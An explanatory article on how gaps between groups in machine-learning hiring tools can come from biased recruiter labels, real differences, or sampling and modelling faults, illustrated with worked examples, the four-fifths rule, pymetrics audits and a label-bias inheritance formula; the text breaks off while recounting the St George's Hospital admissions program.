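# Whether group gaps in AI hiring tools come from biased labels or from real differences

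## How a hiring tool learns from past records, and where a gap between groups can come from

Many employers use software to sort job applications before a person looks at them. The software scans each résumé, predicts how suitable the applicant is, and passes a shortlist to a recruiter. Many of these tools are machine-learning models, which means that a program works out the rule for predicting suitability from the employer's records of earlier applicants, instead of a person writing it.

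A hiring tool sometimes gives lower scores to one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, than to another. The cause can't be determined from the size of the gap. Recruiters may have undervalued the group when they made the records. The group's applicants may have been less prepared for this job, perhaps because of unfair treatment years earlier. The gap may also come from badly collected data or a poor model. An employer who guesses wrong can entrench discrimination or waste time correcting accurate records.

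### Features, labels and training

A company that hires salespeople might build a résumé screener from its archive of past applications, each of which a recruiter has marked "good" or "not good". The builder turns every résumé into features, the inputs that a model can calculate with, such as years of sales experience, highest degree, and whether certain words appear. Some tools replace these hand-picked features with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the whole text. The recruiter's verdict is the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict for each person. It is a decision label because it records what a recruiter decided. Sales figures or length of stay, which exist only after hiring, would be outcome labels.

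Training is a search for a formula that turns the features into a number close to the label. In a simple screener, the formula is a weighted sum, with a certain number of points for each year of experience and another number for a degree. The program starts with arbitrary weights, scores the past applicants, compares the scores with the labels (1 for "good", 0 for "not good"), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes the result as Ŷ = f(X), where X is the features, f is the learned formula and Ŷ is the prediction. A new applicant has features but no label yet, so the formula estimates it. A decision rule then turns the estimate into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, where everyone who scores above it goes forward.

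The program measures its errors against the recruiters' verdicts, not against true quality, meaning how well a person would do the job. It therefore counts reproducing a recruiter's mistake as accurate and correcting it as an error. Deleting the applicant's sex or ethnicity from the file may not help much, because other inputs can act as proxy features, which reveal group membership without naming it. A first name or attendance at a women's college often does this.

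### From potential to score

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) introduced three terms that later researchers adopted. The "construct space" contains the qualities one would like to base a decision on, the "observed space" contains what one can measure, and the "decision space" contains the resulting predictions or decisions. In their hiring example, an employer wants to predict productivity. An applicant's knowledge of the job would be a good guide, but the employer cannot see it directly and counts years of experience instead.

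Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, apply the same distinction to what a model predicts rather than to its inputs. They write Y′ for the attribute that matters, Y for the label and Ŷ for the model's output. For instance, a university wants students who will succeed, but success is vague, so its model learns to predict graduation within six years. In their other example, a court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records show only whether the police caught earlier defendants doing so. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. If so, the records are less accurate for one group than for the other. The equivalent problem in hiring is label bias, a systematic difference between groups in how far labels depart from true quality.

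Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, add an earlier stage at which a gap can arise. They distinguish the potential people have at birth from the abilities they have realized by the time they apply, and they call the influences in between, such as schools, family money and connections, "Life's Bias". Friedler and colleagues had noticed the distinction but set it aside because it made no difference to their mathematics. Hertweck and colleagues object that merging the two hides the stage at which a difference arises. This is a good objection when looking for the source of a gap, because two groups with equal potential can have unequal true quality when they apply, and correcting the labels will not change that.

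The whole chain then runs as follows:

potential → true quality → recorded label → tool's score

The same applicant can be set back at every step. Suppose a woman has a talent for sales but cannot afford to take an unpaid internship, so she works odd jobs and at 23 sells less well than she might have. A recruiter who doubts that women can close a deal rates her even lower. A screening tool trained on his ratings then misreads the layout of her résumé and takes off a few more points. Her final score combines all three losses, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

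### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B applied to the company. Recruiters recorded 40% of A and 32% of B as "good", and their verdicts on A were all correct. The 32% for B could have arisen in at least two ways.

In world 1, group B is as strong as group A, with 400 qualified applicants, but recruiters wrongly marked down 80 of them, or one in five. In world 2, only 320 members of group B are qualified, and recruiters judged them all correctly.

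| | Group A, either world | Group B, world 1 | Group B, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Qualified but recorded as "not good" | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Recorded as "good" | 400 | 320 | 320 |

Those 80 people would have sold well in world 1 but not in world 2, yet their résumés are marked "not good" in both archives. If the résumés are also the same, the two archives are identical, and a training program will produce the same screener from either one. This problem does not depend on the particular numbers used here.

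Nor do the two worlds exhaust the possibilities. Write q for the share of group B that is qualified and m for the share of those people whom recruiters wrongly mark down. As long as recruiters never pass an unqualified applicant, the records require only that

q × (1 − m) = 0.32

World 1 has q = 0.40 and m = 0.20, and world 2 has q = 0.32 and m = 0. But q = 0.36 with m = 1/9 fits the archive equally well, and there label bias and a real difference (a difference between the groups in true quality itself) each account for half of the gap. Friedler and colleagues allow for this case when they note that biased observation can widen a difference that already exists. Even q = 0.50 with m = 0.36 fits. In that world group B is the stronger group, and the recruiters caused all of its recorded deficit. The archive fixes only the product q(1 − m), which is 0.32 in all four cases. Some people assume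 that the records match true quality and others assume that the groups are equal, and both assumptions fit the archive.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of such a gap is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires employers to have this ratio calculated in a yearly audit of their hiring tools. In the rules' example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 reach an interview, so their selection rate is 40%. For a tool that gives scores instead of a yes or no, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

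If the company advances exactly the applicants whom its recruiters recorded as "good", the impact ratio for group B is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80. This is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, introduced the guidelines in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate of less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate of more than four-fifths that way. With one fewer success in group B, the ratio would be 0.7975, which is below the threshold.

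The line is only a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a difference of eight percentage points is nearly four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Vendors of hiring tools have nonetheless treated the rule as a hard constraint, according to research that Hertweck and colleagues cite.

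The rule's standing is now in doubt. After the Justice Department called the guidelines unlawful in an opinion of June 9, 2026, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action for November 2026, but no final rule had appeared when the article was published. New York's audits are based on the city's own rules.

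The ratio alone can't be used to find the source of a gap. It is 0.80 in both world 1 and world 2 because it is calculated from selection rates, without any measure of true quality.

### Two meanings of "representative"

A vendor whose tool shows such a gap may reply that the training data are representative. This can be true without answering the complaint. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that, in statistics, a sample is representative if it contains the key characteristics of a population in similar proportions. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) returns to older advice from the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who held that the term is vague until someone specifies what it means. The paper recommends stating which population the sample came from, by what method, and for what purpose.

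When a vendor says its data are representative, the claim can be understood in two ways. It may mean that the archive matches the population of past decisions: it covers all offices and years, includes the rejected files, and contains group B in its proper proportion. A buyer may instead take it to mean that the label "good" in the archive is a valid measure of who would do the job well, but representative sampling does not make the label valid. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) makes a related point about the shared datasets that researchers use as benchmarks, which can carry earlier choices about selection, classification and measurement from one study into the next.

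More data helps only with the first meaning. If the 1,000 applicants from group B are a random sample from a much larger stream judged by the same recruiters, the share recorded as "good" will usually fall within about three percentage points of the long-run figure of 32%. With 100,000 applicants, it will usually fall within about a third of a point. In world 2, the larger sample brings the employer's estimate closer to the true share. In world 1, the true share is 40%, so the employer becomes very sure of a number that is eight points too low. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers the limiting case, an algorithm that estimates a biased label perfectly. Its estimate is the true label plus the recruiters' distortion, so the distortion remains even when there is no estimation error.

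Mistakes that affect both groups equally distort this comparison less. If the recruiters in world 1 had marked down one in five qualified people in both groups, the archive would show 320 "good" applicants in each, and there would be no gap, even though the company had overlooked 160 qualified people. Friedler and colleagues similarly note that ordinary statistical methods can handle random noise in the measurements, but that noise skewed by group is a different problem. More records of the same kind would not reveal that skew, so the employer needs a different kind of information about the same people, such as a second opinion from someone who cannot tell which group they belong to.

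### Four sources of a gap

**Biased labels** are the source of the gap in world 1. The résumés may be accurate and the model well built, but the past verdicts on candidates are biased. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes the pure case, in which the unbiased features are available but the observed label is a biased and noisy stand-in for a fair label that nobody sees. A record can be biased in this way even when it looks like a plain list of facts. Hertweck and colleagues take an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, in which lenders quietly allow men more time to repay, so men and women who are equally good at repaying end up with different credit histories.

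**Real differences caused by injustice** arise before anyone assigns a label. Hertweck and colleagues imagine groups with the same average potential to become salespeople. One group has less money, so its members more often work odd jobs while others take unpaid internships. By the time they apply, the groups really do differ in skill. World 2 could have this history. A recruiter who records the difference correctly has made no measurement error, even if injustice caused the difference.

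**Real differences with other causes** are hard to find, at least for whole populations. Hertweck and colleagues concede that if two groups start with equal potential, it seems improbable that their members would make different choices with nothing unfair behind the pattern. Their best candidate for a cause that isn't unfair is parents reading bedtime stories to their children, which is more common in some cultures than in others and which some philosophers would never call unjust. Recruiting can also create a real difference between groups of applicants. The EEOC guidelines mention special recruiting programmes that make the minority or female candidates in a pool atypical of those who normally apply. Suppose the company advertised to group B at colleges, while group A heard about the job from working salespeople. Group B's applicants would then be less experienced on average, and we could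 infer little about group B at large from the 32%. Good measurements of job performance could show that a difference is real, but not whether its cause was unjust, which is partly a question of values.

**Faults of sampling or modelling** arise when someone assembles the data or fits the model. The records may include too few people from group B for the model to predict well for them, or may omit a variable that matters more for them, such as sales experience gained abroad. The features may also be wrong, as when software fails to recognize a foreign degree. *ProbLog4Fairness* calls this measurement bias and distinguishes it from label bias, because the label depends on a person's true characteristics but the model receives a distorted version of them. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* notes that even an algorithm trained on unbiased labels can be biased.

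An employer can check its own files for this last kind of fault. It sets aside some past applicants before training, runs the finished tool on them, and compares the tool's selections with the recruiters' decisions. Suppose the recruiters passed 40% of group A and 32% of group B, while the tool passes 40% and 26%. The impact ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.65, and the gap grows from eight percentage points to 14. The original eight points were in the labels before training began, and the additional six arose somewhere between the label and the score, where the builder can look for the cause.

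## Find out what the labels record

An employer that has compared its tool's selections with its recruiters' decisions knows how much of the gap was already in the labels. To explain that part, it has to know what the labels are. "Good candidate" isn't an answer, because somebody at some point picked a field in a database and told a program to predict it. The employer should put four questions to whoever built the tool:

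1. What exactly is the label? Ask for the name of the field, the years it covers, and the rule that turned it into a yes, a no or a number.
2. Who made the judgement behind it, and did that person know which group the applicant belonged to?
3. Who has no label?
4. What does the employer want to know instead?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) separates two programs that people often treat as one. The "trainer" takes past data and an objective, such as high sales revenue, and produces the "screener", which scores applicants. Someone had to specify the trainer's objective, so an investigator with access to the records can look it up and ask whether it was a reasonable thing to predict. Nobody can get answers this definite about a human recruiter, who may not know why she preferred one candidate. Builders don't always keep the records this requires,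 and Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make them do so. Even a sensible label doesn't show that a tool is unbiased, because a gap can have other sources.

Most tools use one of a few kinds of label:

| Label | Who or what produces it | Who has no label |
|---|---|---|
| Callback or hire | A recruiter or hiring manager | People who never applied, or whom an earlier filter removed |
| Being one of the current employees chosen as examples | The recruiters who hired them, the managers who kept them, and whoever picked the examples | Rejected applicants, and often the employees whom nobody picked |
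| Manager rating | The manager | Everyone the company turned down, and hires who left before their first review |
| Sales or length of stay | The employee, but also customers, colleagues and the employer | Everyone the company turned down; people still in the job have no final length of stay |

### Callbacks and hires

Li, Raymond and Bergman write in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) that a growing number of firms sell tools that predict suitability from past hiring and performance data, and that employers mostly use them to decide whom to interview first. If the past data are callbacks, these tools "faithfully attempt to reproduce past decisions", as Raghavan and Barocas wrote for Brookings, a US think tank.

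Bias can enter when the recruiter reads a name or applies a rule, such as no gaps in employment, that excludes one group more often without predicting who will do the job well. Unlike a callback, a hire also depends on the interviewers' opinions and the applicant's own choice. Some archives mark a woman who turned down an offer as "not hired".

Audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the group they signal, give the most direct evidence of bias in callbacks. A cheaper check is to remove the names from a sample of old résumés and have new reviewers judge them. If the gap shrinks, the original recruiters were probably reacting to the names. If it doesn't, bias is still possible, because the rest of the résumé may reveal the group and the new reviewers may share the original recruiters' prejudices. Neither check shows which applicants would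 have done the job well.

### Current employees as examples of success

Some employers give a test to a number of their current employees in a role, and the program looks for whatever distinguishes those employees from a comparison group.

A hiring tool trained on a company's current staff can favour applicants of the same race, but only through features that differ between racial groups. If white and Black applicants give the same spread of answers, a model trained only on white employees will score the two groups alike. The vendor pymetrics, which sells hiring tests in the form of online games, therefore overstated the risk in *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It wrote that if a company's successful employees are all white because of biased hiring and promotion, it is "almost guaranteed" that a job-related test will favour white applicants. The company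 was criticizing older tests, but its argument also applies to any tool that learns from current staff.

The choice of comparison group can do as much damage. Suppose a bank trains a tool on 60 of its best analysts and compares them with random members of the public. If 60% of the analysts play a game cautiously and only 40% of the public do, the model awards points for caution. But perhaps 60% of the bank's worst analysts are cautious too. Caution then doesn't help predict who will be a good analyst, and the bank's recruiters may simply have favored cautious people. If caution is also less common in group B, group B will score lower because of a trait that makes no difference to the work.

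The bank could find this out by having its weaker analysts take the test too. It should also count the members of each group among its applicants, hires, current staff and chosen examples. If group B makes up 30% of the staff in the role but 10% of the examples, the bank should explain how it chose them, because the drop could come from bias or from better performance by other staff.

### Manager ratings

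A rating is closer to what the employer wants to know, because it describes someone who has done the job. But it is still one person's opinion of another. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that job evaluations can be biased against minorities. A manager may also give one group the dull assignments and then rate its members lower for achieving little. To look for such bias, the employer can compare ratings with counted output for the same people, or with other managers' ratings of them. It also needs to check whether the rating form asked about work already done or about "potential", which leaves more room for guessing.

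### Sales and length of stay

Numbers depend on the conditions in which people worked, even if they look safer than opinions. Suppose two salespeople each close one deal in ten. The manager passes 200 enquiries to one and 150 to the other, so the first records 20 sales and the second 15. A model trained on sales will rate the second as the weaker seller. Dividing sales by enquiries corrects for the number of enquiries, but not for how promising they were. The best evidence would come from a period in which the company handed out enquiries at random, though customers who prefer to buy from one group would still distort the figures.

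Length of stay has a similar weakness. A woman who leaves after eight months because her manager keeps passing her over gets the same label as one who leaves because she is bored. If women leave sooner in some teams than in others doing the same work, the teams are a more likely cause than the women. The employer should also ask whether it chose this label because it wants long service or just because length of stay is easy to count. Raghavan and colleagues note that many companies don't keep good performance data, so the builder of a tool has to use whatever data exists. They also doubt that anyone can define an objective measure of a "good" employee.

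All labels of this kind are selective labels, meaning they exist only for people the company hired. If its recruiters wrongly rejected good applicants from group B, the company has no sales figures for those applicants that could reveal the mistake.

### What vendors have disclosed

Raghavan and colleagues tried to find out which labels vendors were using. They narrowed 322 recruitment companies to 18 that sold algorithmic screening tests and, in April 2019, read everything on those companies' websites. Eight of the 18 built tests from data on a client's past and current employees. The vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or retention, so an applicant who knew the vendor's method would still not know which label a particular test used.

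Fifteen vendors at least mentioned bias, but only five gave any information about validation, which means checking that a test measures or predicts what it should. Good&Co published several studies, pymetrics had a small case study, and two vendors said only that they had validated their products. The vendors may have done more in private, but the law gave them a reason to concentrate on selection rates. Under the federal guidelines, an employer has to validate a test only if it has a disparate impact, so if a vendor evens out the rates, its client doesn't have to validate the test.

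In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues examined two other products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict an applicant's personality from text. Both gave substantially unstable results, even when the input changed only in ways irrelevant to the job, such as the file format. If an applicant's score depends on how she saved her résumé, it is at best a poor measure of her personality, whatever labels the vendor used for training.

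### How pymetrics built its labels

More is known about pymetrics than about most vendors, because it has given outside researchers access to its code and data. The fullest account of its method comes from Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021. A client first explains to a pymetrics analyst what a role involves and how it measures performance. Employees in that role play the games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the client hands over their performance data. The company then assembles three sets of players:

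- The "in group" consists of high-performing employees in the role, typically 50 to 100 of them.
- The "out group" is a sample from the company's database of players, meant to resemble the people who might apply.
- The "bias group" typically contains more than 10,000 players who volunteered their sex and ethnicity, with each group equally represented. It plays no part in training.

The program learns to tell the in group from the out group by how they played. Staff search for a set of features that separates the two groups well and also satisfies the four-fifths rule when they test the model on the bias group. If they can't find one, the analyst may reconsider with the client which employees should serve as examples.

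*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic design. The model takes game play as input and is trained with at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from the database as negative ones. The label therefore records whether someone was among the employees chosen as examples. Nobody had judged the people used as negative examples unfit for the job, and some of them might have been excellent at it. The model learns how the chosen employees differ from players in general, which may not be how good employees differ from bad ones, as in the example of the imaginary bank.

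Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that measures of high performance also differed between clients and roles, and that pymetrics staff condensed them into the training label. One would have to ask about each model to learn whether its label was based on sales or on managers' opinions. Sometimes one would also have to ask which company's employees were used as examples, since Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company.

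The 2021 audit has limited bearing on label bias. Pymetrics funded it through a grant and employed four of the paper's eight authors, although the Northeastern University team kept control of the tests and findings. The auditors tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the in group. They considered, for example, a client who supplies employees from a single demographic group, or who has one employee play the games 50 times and invents the performance data. They never succeeded. The program either found no model that passed or found one with acceptable selection rates despite the bad data.

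That second result is reassuring about selection rates but worrying about labels. A model can pass the four-fifths test even though someone has tampered with its examples of success, because the test compares pass rates and doesn't measure job performance. The auditors had agreed in advance not to examine whether the games predict performance, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

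### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The records included the model's score for each application and its recommendation, either "recommend" or "do not recommend". The comparisons use only the applicants who had stated their race, about 40% of the total. Each pooled ratio below is a group's overall recommendation rate divided by the white rate, which was the highest.

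| Group | Share recommended | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, which agrees with an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers. But some positions show adverse impact when each is tested separately, as the federal guidelines do with jobs. A position counted as having adverse impact if the group's ratio there was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The test left out positions where too few applicants had stated their race, so the table counts 772 positions for Black applicants rather than 1,746. Of the 772,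 136 showed adverse impact at first, and 82 still did after a standard correction for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions.

Pooling can hide such gaps because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. As an invented illustration, suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 72% of the Black applicants and 64% of the white ones for the warehouse job, but 35% and 50% for the finance job. The pooled rates are 53.5% and 57%, a ratio of 0.94, while the ratio for the finance job is 0.70. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers accepted the company's arithmetic but thought it had asked the wrong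 question. They were right, because applicants' chances depend on the rate for the job they apply for, not the pooled rate.

Many positions failed even though every model had to pass a four-fifths test before release. The most likely reason is that the company ran that test on its bias group, while the study counted the people who applied. Applicants for one job at one bank may play the games differently from a balanced sample of the whole database.

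None of this identifies the source of the gaps, just as the ratio of 0.80 could not distinguish world 1 from world 2. At the imaginary finance job, the model may favour a style of play that is less common among the Black applicants. The bank may have promoted people with that style for no good reason, or the style may matter for the work. The games may also have measured one group badly. Wilson and colleagues mention that people play some games differently on a phone than on a computer and that pymetrics adjusts for this. If the adjustment were slightly off, a group that mostly used phones could lose points.

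Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who the bank's examples were, how the bank picked them, and how well people with high and low scores later did the job. Bommasani and colleagues had none of this information. They state that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity, and they couldn't see how pymetrics had developed each model. Their finding of adverse impact doesn't depend on such data, because it concerns only who got recommended. The Stanford HAI summary's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" needs more support, because it implies a comparison with another way of screening the same applicants, which the study didn't include.

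## Work out what a model learns from biased decisions

An employer may find that its tool learned from callbacks, and suspect that its recruiters were unfair to group B. Many people would conclude at once that the tool must be unfair to group B as well. They are often right, but the conclusion needs four premises, and an employer can examine each of them:

1. The labels are decision labels, such as callbacks.
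2. The decisions disfavour a group, meaning that recruiters pass fewer of its members than of equally good applicants from other groups.
3. The inputs reveal who belongs to the group, at least roughly.
4. Training rewards agreement with the labels.

If all four are true, a model that takes points off applicants who resemble group B will agree with the recruiters more often than a model that treats everyone alike, so training will push the weights in that direction even if nobody intends it. The argument has exceptions. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, concludes from a formal model that an algorithm can remove past recruiters' bias if their decisions were inconsistent enough.

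### When the inputs carry no sign of the group

In world 1, 400 people in each group were qualified, and recruiters wrongly marked down 80 of those in group B. Suppose that all qualified applicants, and only they, hold a certificate, and that the model's only input is whether an applicant has one. Recruiters marked 720 of the 800 certificate holders "good", so the model gives every holder a score of 0.90. Without the recruiters' bias the score would have been 1.00, but every holder's score falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The certificate doesn't reveal an applicant's group, so the model cannot treat group B differently. Few jobs have such a certificate, but where one exists, the employer could also use it to detect the bias by counting the holders its recruiters rejected.

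Suppose the résumés also list a club that everyone in group B and nobody in group A belongs to. The tool gives certificate holders a score of 1.00 if they are from group A and 0.80 if they are from group B. If the company has 400 interview places, all go to group A. A random draw of 400 from the people the recruiters had passed would have included about 178 from group B. The tool does more damage than the recruiters, who marked down one in five qualified people from group B, because it lowers the score of every qualified person in that group by a fifth.

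Most clues are weaker than this. Suppose half of group B's certificate holders mention a certain hobby, and a tenth of group A's do. Recruiters passed 200 of the 240 holders with the hobby and 520 of the 560 without it, so the model scores those with the hobby 0.83 and those without it 0.93. The hobby has nothing to do with the job, and the 40 holders in group A who share it also get the lower score.

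| What the model sees | Average score of qualified people in A | Average score of qualified people in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Certificate and hobby | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Certificate and club | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Real applications seem closer to the bottom row than to the top one. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel trained a model to predict applicants' gender from embeddings of their applications to a master's program. When given one man's application and one woman's, the model correctly identified which was which 99.6% of the time. The researchers then replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender with neutral wording. A model trained on these versions still got 81.3% of such pairs right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

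In *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction*, Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025) used simulated recruitment to see what models do with such clues. Each vacancy had five applicants, and each applicant had 15 characteristics: five that mattered for the job, five that exposed people to bias, and five that merely correlated with those. Most of the models they tried found the best applicant about 97% of the time after training on correct selections, but only about 55% of the time in the worst cases after training on biased ones.

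When the researchers withheld the characteristics that exposed people to bias, a logistic regression (a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes) put weight on correlated characteristics instead. With heavily biased records, withholding the bias-prone characteristics improved predictions by around 25% if the correlation was 0.2, and hardly at all if it was 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.8 between two variables is very rare in management research. But a résumé contains hundreds of weak clues, and the 81.3% suggests that a model can combine them.

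### How much bias the model inherits

Isley, Gaebler and Goel turned the inheritance argument into a formula. They measure a model's bias by making two versions of every application, one that presents the applicant as a man and one that presents the same applicant as a woman. The model scores both, and its bias is the average male score minus the average female score. Then:

bias with biased labels = bias with correct labels + (label-error gap × group signal)

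The label-error gap is the average error in men's labels minus the average error in women's. If recruiters overrate men by one point and underrate women by one point, the gap is two points. The group signal is how much switching from the female to the male version raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. It is 0 if the inputs contain no information about gender and 1 if they reveal it with certainty.

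The proof is short. Write each recorded label as Y + B, where Y is the correct label and B is the error. The best prediction of the sum is the best prediction of Y plus the best prediction of B. The model does not know the applicant's gender, so its best prediction of B is a blend of the two groups' average errors:

predicted error = β_f + (β_m − β_f) × π

Here β_m and β_f are the average label errors for men and women, and π is the probability, given the inputs, that the applicant is a man. Switching from the female to the male version changes π but not β_m or β_f. The predicted error therefore changes by the label-error gap times the change in π, which is the last term of the formula.

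The same arithmetic gives the hobby's row in the table above. Among certificate holders, recruiters underrated group B by 0.20 on average and made no errors about group A. Someone with the hobby has a 17% chance of belonging to group A, and someone without it has a 64% chance. That probability averages 60% across group A's members and 40% across group B's, so the group signal is about 0.19. Multiplying the signal by 0.20 gives the gap of 0.04.

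The formula assumes that the error depends only on the applicant's group. This assumption fails if, for example, recruiters mark down only those women who have taken a career break. The formula also assumes that the model has learned everything it can from the data. Even with limited data, it holds almost exactly for the weighted sums that Isley, Gaebler and Goel mainly used. It holds less closely for more complicated models.

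### An experiment with bias of a known size

Nobody knows the true size of the bias in a real archive of decisions, so Isley, Gaebler and Goel added bias of a known size to the scores of 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as correct. They then raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's by a random amount averaging b, so the label-error gap was 2b.

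The researchers trained the model on an embedding of about 1,000 numbers, computed from the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts, and gave the model no field for gender. They made the male and female versions by using language models to change pronouns, titles, family terms and gendered memberships, and by swapping in names of past applicants from the same country.

The group signal came out at 0.91. With b = 1, the labels therefore add 2 × 0.91, or about 1.8 points, to the model's bias in favour of men. The model's bias with correct labels was −0.64, which means that it slightly favoured women before anyone had touched the scores. That figure is uncertain, with a margin of 0.56 either way. Putting the numbers into the formula gives:

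| b | Label-error gap | Bias inherited from the labels | Total bias in favour of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 3.91 |

The bias the researchers measured broadly matched these predictions. They also looked at who would get in if the program admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. The share of women among those admitted fell steeply as b grew and was close to zero at b = 2.5. An advantage of about four points is very large when most applicants' correct scores lie within seven points of one another. The average correct score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

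The row for b = 0.35 shows that checking a tool by swapping names and pronouns can miss biased labels. The labels in that row underrate women relative to men by 0.7 points, but the swap would show no bias because the model's earlier tilt towards women happens to cancel their effect.

The bias a model inherits also depends on which embedding it uses. With a different, openly available embedding model, the group signal was 0.67, so b = 1 would add about 1.3 points instead of 1.8. Two vendors could therefore train on the same biased archive and sell tools with different amounts of bias.

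The bias added in the experiment was against women as such, which is a large simplification. In a further test, the researchers rewarded business, economics and engineering majors, who were disproportionately men, and penalized all others. Models that used a checklist of admissions criteria, including the applicant's major, showed almost no bias when the researchers compared male and female versions of the same application. But the models selected weaker applicants as the reward grew. Changing a pronoun doesn't change the applicant's major, so the comparison missed a distortion that helped men more often than women. Hiring records would contain the same kind of bias if recruiters overvalued something that men have more often.

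### How correct labels can produce a gap

The tilt of −0.64 appeared even though the labels were assumed to be correct. Isley, Gaebler and Goel show that it can come from information missing from the inputs. For a model that computes a weighted sum, the bias equals each feature's average change between the female and male versions, multiplied by that feature's weight and summed over all features. So there is a bias if features that change with gender also carry weight. They can gain that weight from unfair labels or because another feature is missing.

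Suppose that admissions officers rightly give two points for public service, which 60% of the women and 30% of the men have done. The model's inputs reveal gender but not public service, so the best it can do is give each woman the women's average of 1.2 points and each man the men's average of 0.6. If a man is presented as a woman, his score rises by 0.6 points, even though every label was correct and the average for each group is right. Applicants who have done public service get too few points, especially the men, who get 0.6 instead of two.

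Missing features could also explain the real −0.64. When the researchers used a broader set of features, including details of past academic performance that the embeddings had captured poorly, the tilt almost disappeared. They also compared the officers' scores for men and women who were alike on the several hundred criteria the staff considered important. Men scored 0.17 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The officers were apparently even-handed, and the model had favoured women because gender stood in for information it lacked.

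In hiring, this could easily work against women. If an important qualification were missing from the inputs and more common among men, the model would score an applicant lower for signs that she is a woman, even if recruiters had judged everyone correctly. A maths test alone wouldn't show whether this had happened, because a missing feature and biased labels can produce exactly the same penalty in the finished model.

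### St George's Hospital Medical School

The clearest historical case of inheritance comes from university admissions. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to decide which applicants to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and set out to imitate the process. He hoped to save time and make the decisions more consistent. Franglen wrote the rules himself, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he too was trying to reproduce human decisions. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that he modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a correlation of 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it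 was doing all the initial selection.

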